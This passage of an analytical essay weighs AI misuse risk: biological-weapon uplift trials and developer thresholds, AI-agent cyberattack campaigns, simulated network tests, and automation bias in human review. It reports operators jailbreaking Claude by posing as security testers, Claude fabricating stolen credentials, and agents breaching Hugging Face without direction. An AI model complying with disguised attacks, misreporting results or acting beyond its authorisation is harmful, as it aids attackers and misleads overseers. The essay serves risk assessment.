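*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the main study of the cult's weapons work. It drew on long interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thought the cult's biological and chemical programmes had needed different kinds of skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the study's launch, whereas someone with the right training in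 chemistry can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Aum had an aim, money, scientists and time, which should have given it good chances at many steps. Its failure with biological weapons suggests that at least one of the remaining steps was very hard. Organisation may have been part of the difficulty, since money and clever recruits are not enough for a working laboratory. The members of a weapons team also have to teach each other, notice each other's mistakes and keep their work secret.

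Persistence did not solve the problem either. Bleek concluded that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. If each attempt at a step had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of passing it. But people who do not understand why an attempt failed are likely to fail again for the same reason, so their attempts are not independent. A good adviser would help most here, because one correct diagnosis could improve every later attempt.

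A single cult is weak evidence about how other groups would fare, and the predictions that followed the subway attack were not much better as a guide. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in that time. This record is somewhat reassuring, but all of it dates from before would-be attackers could get help from AI.

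### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

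For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how a virologist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and did not let them ask other people for help. The LLMs were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

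Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main measure would be completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With nine successes in total, chance could easily account for the gap.

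After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that LLMs help at all. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave a ratio of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), much lower than the 2.9 that the chain model would give for three tasks at 1.42 each. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty and in how useful the LLMs were, and some of the same able people passed each of them.

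The LLMs helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with LLMs also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Their confidence in the LLMs fell over the weeks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

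Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is fair, but that confidence should be limited. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could therefore have missed an effect large enough to matter a great deal for the risk of terrorism.

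A real group would have more to do than the participants did, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Producing a virus is also only part of an attack. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks, and its members could work together. If five people like those in the internet-only group had tried separately, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would complete the core tasks would have been about 29%. Having more people might have helped more than access to an LLM from 2025.

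The results are weak evidence about later models. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's organisers notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organiser also thinks such trials may underestimate real-world capability, because participants can be slow to learn how to use AI well and outsiders may need months to build better tools around a model. For instance, 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded an image, although a picture might have helped an LLM identify what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at growing cells, so it isn't clear how much this mattered.

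The same post calls for new trials about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. No research group appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

### Bad advice and clumsy hands

LLMs look much more useful when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The LLMs often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices often weren't getting the best answers the LLMs could give.

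The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that leading experts scored 22% on average and novices with LLMs scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without a human, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The obvious explanation for the gap between these scores and the laboratory trial's results is that novices lack the manual skill to use the scientific knowledge LLMs can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and LLM conversations. They analyzed only one core task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that required no laboratory skill.

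Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with LLMs as having asked for the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. It looked as if most of them had failed at the bench. But many had asked for several materials, including wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. The corrected counts form a real chain:

| Stage of the task | People with LLMs who reached it | Share of those at the previous stage |
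|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

About 21% of the people who reached the bench with the right materials succeeded on the original count, and as many as 41% may have done so on the corrected count. At the 41% rate, about 25 of the 60 people who asked for materials would have finished if all of them had received and followed correct advice. That estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the wrong materials may also have been less skilled at lab work. Even so, bad advice accounted for a large part of what had looked like a lack of skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the LLMs often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

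Errors in a model's advice are easier to fix than a novice's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. But they tested the advice, not whether novices could follow it. Better advice on this task also would not have got the participants through the two other core tasks they had to pass.

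### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. Those who regard it as a lasting barrier can point to Aum's failure in biology and to the low completion rates in the trial. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. He said a researcher must be able to tell why a delicate experiment has failed and how to change the next one, which nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

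In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They write for SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They agree that this last skill is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest path to misuse doesn't require it.

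Their evidence is that many people have learned the basics. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms. The trial also gives their view some support, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

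But most of those students had teachers, colleagues and a laboratory that somebody else ran. Jia and colleagues themselves mention "communal" tacit knowledge, which is held by a team rather than any one member, and a small group working in secret would find this hard to acquire. Given how many people have basic skill, there should also have been more attacks by now if that skill were the only barrier to a mass-casualty weapon. Either the weapon takes more than basic skill, or hardly anyone who has the skill wants to use it that way.

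David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit concerned with existential risks, prefers the second explanation. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," he told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this but argues that if the main protection is that few people have both the motive and the skill, a tool that supplies the skill removes it. He worries that a large number of people might want to kill millions if it were easy. Nobody knows how many such people there are, and the chance of an attack depends on that number as much as on how much AI would help them.

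The disagreement is therefore partly about which skills an attack requires, which is hard to settle in public because a convincing answer would also help attackers. It is also about whether AI can replace expert judgement. The sceptics' position on this has weakened since 2025, because the best models now match teams of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting. The person using the model may still miss what has gone wrong, describe it badly or carry out the correction poorly. The trial is the best evidence that this problem is serious, but it tested models that gave much worse advice than the best current ones.

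In the chain model, partly trained people are a bigger worry than complete novices. AI help with knowledge adds 15 percentage points for a group already competent at lab work (the top row of the first table), but almost nothing for a group of beginners (the bottom row). METR points out in its post that the trial tested only novices, and that studies of how much AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are trying something new.

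### What developers test for

AI companies run their own tests before releasing a model. In one Anthropic test, described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had basic internet resources, and others also had Anthropic's Claude model with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

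A test like this can be run after a model is finished and before it is released, but it measures only the quality of a plan. It can show uplift in the steps that depend on knowledge, but not in the lab work. Anthropic still has to use this kind of evidence to decide what protections a model needs. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

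By 2026 Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. *CB Threat Models*, which gives this definition, records that the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new chemical or biological weapon.

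In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2, which the company called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In July Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 the same way on both thresholds. It thought, but was not certain, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons.

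The CB-1 finding is compatible with the laboratory trial. It concerns newer models, and a company that treats a model as having a capability is taking a precaution, even if no one has watched a novice use the model successfully. The finding is a developer's judgement about its own product, based mostly on desk work, and is not evidence that novices can now make weapons.

CB-2 is harder to interpret because Anthropic reworded it. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, notes that the earlier text was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to satisfy, because a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. This matters for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says gives that much help but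 does not replace such a specialist.

Outsiders can judge only from the published evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's case that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also falls short of CB-2, pointed out that the company depends on tests that take a lot of human labour. The latest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026. Human tests are probably better for judging whether a model could replace an expert, but they are slow, and Anthropic releases models every few weeks.

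### Forecasts of an epidemic

Analysts have mostly asked experts to guess the probability of an attack, since neither trials nor thresholds provide it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if LLMs gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

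Models have since matched such teams, but 1.5% may still not be the right estimate for today, because the experts gave it before the laboratory trial showed that a high test score had meant little for practical lab work. The institute later surveyed 77 people about that trial, and Parry, Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

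The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but even they expected LLMs to double the success rate. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition of a major outbreak included accidental leaks and outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so not all of that risk comes from terrorists.

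Parry and colleagues also found that the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial showed 25% of people succeeding with LLMs and only 5% without. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the estimated risk. The respondents evidently regarded laboratory skill as one link among several, as the chain model suggests, and part of the risk does not involve novices using AI. Respondents expected the success rate with LLMs to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated LLMs in 2025 and may have overcorrected, since, according to Parry and colleagues, AI has outpaced most near-term forecasts on benchmarks.

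*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to calculate the risk with a model based on historical cases and expert judgements, instead of asking for a direct estimate. Suppose AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a fairly complex virus, and a separate study of attack planning also found significant effects. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which in the model equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

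The calculation assumes a gain of ten percentage points in the ability to make a whole virus. In the laboratory trial, people with LLMs did better by that much at growing cells, but no better on the three core tasks combined. Most of the harm in the calculation also comes from rare events. An extra 0.5% chance of an epidemic each year produces 10,000 expected deaths a year only if the average epidemic kills about two million people. That is about 150,000 times as many as died in the Tokyo attack, and a fifth of the ten million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe.

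## Cyberattacks in which a few people direct many AI agents

Nearly all the work of a cyberattack happens on computers, so an operator can hand it over to AI agents. In this kind of *delegation*, the operator chooses the targets and approves the most important steps, while the agents look for weaknesses, break in and sort through what they find. By contrast, a novice who asks an LLM how to grow a virus still has to do the laboratory work.

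A hacker who gets advice from an AI becomes more skilled, but he can still attack only as many companies as he has time for. If he delegates the work to thirty agents, he can attack thirty companies at once, and renting another agent is much easier than recruiting another criminal he can trust. He may not need to understand the computers he is attacking, because the agents can work out the details.

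An operator needs to be able to organise the agents. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that this ability, which it calls orchestration, has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk operators from low-risk ones. The study covered only people Anthropic had caught, so the conclusion may not hold for more careful operators.

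### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of delegation is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins.

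The operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be security professionals who were testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It describes four kinds of human decision:

- which organisations to target
- whether to move from studying a target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network
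- which data to take and keep

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator's review took five to twenty minutes.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

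Many security experts doubted the account. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reports that some called it "made up". One critic, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations use to check whether the same attacker has reached them. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the group's open-source tools. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's autonomy and played down the human input, and some suspected the claims were marketing.

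The complaint about missing evidence is strong, because nobody outside Anthropic could verify the campaign from what the company published. The complaint about ordinary tools is weaker, because Anthropic had itself stressed that the tools were ordinary, and its claim was about how little human work it took to run them. The 80–90% figure is doubtful for another reason. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of activity on its own service and could not see any work the operators did elsewhere, so the human share could be larger than the figure implies.

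GTG-1002 was well resourced and could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. Using AI mostly allowed it to attack many of them at once. So even if the account is accurate, the campaign doesn't show that AI can enable amateurs to carry out espionage.

### How many agents one person can direct

The figures from GTG-1002 give a rough idea of how many attacks one operator can supervise. If an agent works for a time T between decisions, and the operator spends a time h on each decision, the largest number of attacks that one operator can keep going is:

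N = (T + h) / h

At the upper end of Anthropic's first example, the AI works for four hours and a person reviews the results for ten minutes, so one person could run 25 attacks at once. In the second example, the AI works for six hours and the review takes twenty minutes, so one person could run 19. Anthropic's overall estimate, that people do only 10–20% of the work on each target, implies a smaller gain: they can handle five to ten times as many targets as people who do all of it. The examples probably give higher numbers because they leave out other human work, such as building the system and deciding what to do with stolen data.

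Fabricated results further reduce the number of attacks an operator can run. If he needed an hour to check each four-hour block of work, he could run only five.

An operator could also stop checking his agents' work. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker do almost that. According to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, the hacker gave his agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, usually after about 23 hours of work on each. Fagerland estimated that the attacks cost roughly $5,000, or $50 for each success. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reports that he had previously assumed such agents needed at least some supervision.

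The agents failed at more than nine in ten sites, but at that price the hacker could afford the failures. His gains are less clear. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that they had accessed anything sensitive, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. An operator who doesn't have to supervise his agents can attack many more targets, but he still has to work out which break-ins are valuable and exploit them.

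Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes one person, apparently in Taiwan, who targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. His 12 agents had separate roles and didn't communicate with one another, so he had to coordinate them himself. Commercial AI models helped him build the system but refused to carry out attacks, so he used weaker models that he ran himself. He still obtained medical and personal data from universities and emergency services.

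### Newer campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they do not show what most misuse looks like. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases, which it had not done for GTG-1002.

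| Operators | What they did with AI agents |
|---|---|
| A Russian-aligned spy, consistent with the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month |
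| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which can work like passwords, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| A lone French-speaking political activist | Took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |

The group with the undergraduates had its agents study organisations around the world, and the agents kept working while the operators were away. The operators concentrated their own hands-on work on victims in China. The activist ran his agents for a month without paying for them, using access he had stolen from Anthropic's customers.

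TrendAI, a security company with no connection to Anthropic, has found better evidence that such attacks go beyond one company's products. It found an operation with 44 agents that checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses during a short period in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Nicholas Butts, a director of AI and cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, told NDTV that AI was still not better at hacking than the best humans. The attackers he sees often get in through flaws that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster and on a larger scale.

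In November 2026 Google announced what it called the first attack in which AI found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google's researchers discovered the system on a server its operator had left exposed. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's claim that the attack was the first is questionable, since Fagerland had described complete break-ins without human help a month earlier, and Anthropic had claimed a similar first in 2025.

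"No human involvement" also describes only part of the crime. Somebody built the system, connected it to AI models and set it to work, so this was still a human-AI system with an operator who intended harm. In July 2026, AI agents linked to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, but that attack falls outside the class because no operator had directed them to do it.

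### Tests on simulated networks

Criminals don't publish their failures, so tests give a better idea of how reliable the agents are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

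| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, and chance could easily produce a difference between three and six successes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's first published result for GPT-5.5 was two out of ten. The general improvement is much clearer. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 come close to completing the whole simulation.

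AISI also uses a collection of shorter tasks to estimate the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and both did so well that even the longest tasks could not measure their limits.

These results come from simulated networks that have no security staff watching for intruders and lack many of the tools a company would use to detect or block an attack. An agent is also not penalized for setting off an alarm, which might get it locked out of a real company's network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

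A later test of a newer OpenAI model had broadly similar results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular judged that hackers could use the model to do meaningful harm to real systems, though it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The tests also leave out the operator, so they could underestimate the danger. According to thinkingaides, in *Security Jujitsu*, the researchers who described AISI's simulations regarded people and AI working together as "the most operationally relevant threat model". The first version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first. A skilled person might have helped it past them. The newer version completed Cooling Tower without help in three of ten attempts. It might have completed many more with an expert's help, but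 these tests don't measure how many.

### From a costly attack to a catastrophic one

The operators in these campaigns mostly wanted data, money or access, and the published accounts do not describe deaths or long failures of essential services. More attacks of the same kind would cost a great deal, but together they would not kill ten million people. To kill that many, an attack would have to deprive a very large number of people of things they need to survive, or start a war.

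Power, water, health care and finance often back each other up. A hospital can run on generators during a blackout as long as fuel arrives, but the fuel supplier needs electricity for its pumps and a way to take payment. If several of these services fail at once, the usual emergency plans may fail too. Delegating work to AI agents makes simultaneous attacks easier to staff, because one team can attack many organisations at once.

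Shutting down a company's equipment is still much harder than breaking into its website, but there are signs that attackers can reach some physical systems. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) mentions a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration that some people blame on Iran. Neither case comes close to a national blackout, and a utility may be able to run some equipment by hand if its computers fail.

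The death toll depends heavily on how quickly services recover. Suppose an attack doubles the death rate among 100 million people, of whom 0.8% would normally die each year. It would cause about 67,000 extra deaths in a month, less than a hundredth of the ten million that would make it a global catastrophe. Reaching that threshold would take more than twelve years, or fifteen months if the attack affected a billion people. It could happen far sooner if water and food ran out, because the death rate could then rise much faster. But an attack whose damage engineers can repair within days is very unlikely to kill ten million people.

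Attackers can try to slow the repairs. The French-speaking activist tampered with one victim's backups, apparently so that restoring the system would let him back in. It would be much harder to do this to thousands of different organisations, whose staff would start warning each other as soon as they noticed. To cause a long, worldwide failure, an operator would need an enormous number of successful attacks and a way to keep defenders from undoing them.

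A cyberattack could start a war that the attacker never intended, and the war could kill far more people than the attack itself. A government that loses electricity and communications might think an enemy is about to invade and strike back before it knows who was responsible. AI makes this mistake easier. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. Researchers thought the operator with 12 agents looked like a state-backed group, although he seems to have worked alone. A cyberattack could have the same effect as a false warning in a nuclear system.

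Deliberate catastrophe is less likely because few attackers have a reason to cause one. A thief needs victims who can pay, and a spy usually wants the target's computers to keep running. The operators with a reason to cause mass disruption are mainly terrorists and states at war, and states have to fear retaliation. Escalation by mistake is a more plausible route to global catastrophe, since it requires much less technical success and no wish to kill millions.

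### Whether defenders gain as much

Anthropic says it releases models that can do this because the same abilities help defenders. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the GTG-1002 campaign. A company can use the same agents as a thief to find flaws in its software, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it.

There is some practical evidence that AI can help defenders. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for security problems. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Defenders also know their own systems, can search them openly and may get the best models first, because developers restrict access to the most cyber-capable ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes work with the National Cyber Security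 Centre on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond faster, and on how defenders can keep an advantage.

Attackers who rely on speed can also be easier to catch. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools Google studied left conspicuous traces. Organisations that monitor their systems may therefore notice such an attack, but many have nobody to do this.

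But finding a flaw protects people only once they install the correction, or patch. Attackers can also use the patch to locate the flaw. The system that Google found compared software before and after each update to work out what had changed, and then built an attack on organisations that hadn't updated. If a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to exploit the flaw, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI reduces the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29. AI that helps software companies find more flaws will also lead to more patches, and each one may leave the hospital exposed again.

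Google proposes letting AI fix flaws automatically because people cannot keep up with attacks at machine speed, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. This should work well for a company that can update its software several times a day. It is harder for a hospital or power plant, which may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that people's lives depend on.

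Defenders also have limited time before attackers get similar models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, matched the cyber abilities of leading companies' private models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this trend might not continue after the large improvements of April 2026, so an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview could take longer to arrive.

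AI may well help defenders more than attackers overall, especially at companies with money and good security teams. That would reduce ordinary cybercrime, but the risk of catastrophe depends more on the organisations that adapt slowest. If these include many hospitals, water suppliers and power companies, the most harmful attacks could still be possible even if average security improves.

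## Why human review of AI output can fail

The spies behind the GTG-1002 campaign had to check Claude's output because it sometimes made things up. Operators who mean no harm also have to check AI output for errors. A doctor, engineer or military officer who very much wants to find the AI's mistakes may still approve one that kills people.

Many organisations use AI for *decision support*, in which the AI gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, and a human formally decides. A person has *effective human control* if they have the time, information and authority to reject the AI's output, and do so when it is wrong. An analyst who gets ten seconds per recommendation and no reasons for any of them has only formal control, even if nothing happens until he presses a button.

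Laws and companies often require less than effective control. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. The Act doesn't specify how well those people must understand them. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a human supervises, corrects and approves. The human could do all three without understanding the result.

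Bodkin and colleagues call approval without understanding "meaningless". That is a little too strong, since a manager who can't read code can still refuse to release it after a failed test. But approval alone is not evidence that anyone looked for errors.

### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Accepting a wrong output is an error of commission. A radiologist makes an error of omission if he looks closely only at the scans the software marked as suspicious and overlooks a tumour on another one. Errors of omission are harder to study and correct because they leave no bad recommendation to find afterwards.

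*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research that explains automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to a machine that seems to be working. More reliable machines can therefore make the problem worse. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who sees 50 cases a day has about one error a day to find. At 0.01%, the reviewer has about one every 200 working days, and may have stopped looking for errors before one appears.

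The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's output even when the machine is more reliable. Military history has examples of both mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Training crews only to distrust their computers might therefore prevent some accidents of the first kind but cause more of the second.

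Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

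Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment is better evidence of how willing people are to follow an AI than of how often doing so leads them to a wrong answer.

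Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

| What the participant did | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

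Military training may have made the cadets harder to mislead, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52% for the public. Even after statistical adjustment for this gap, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

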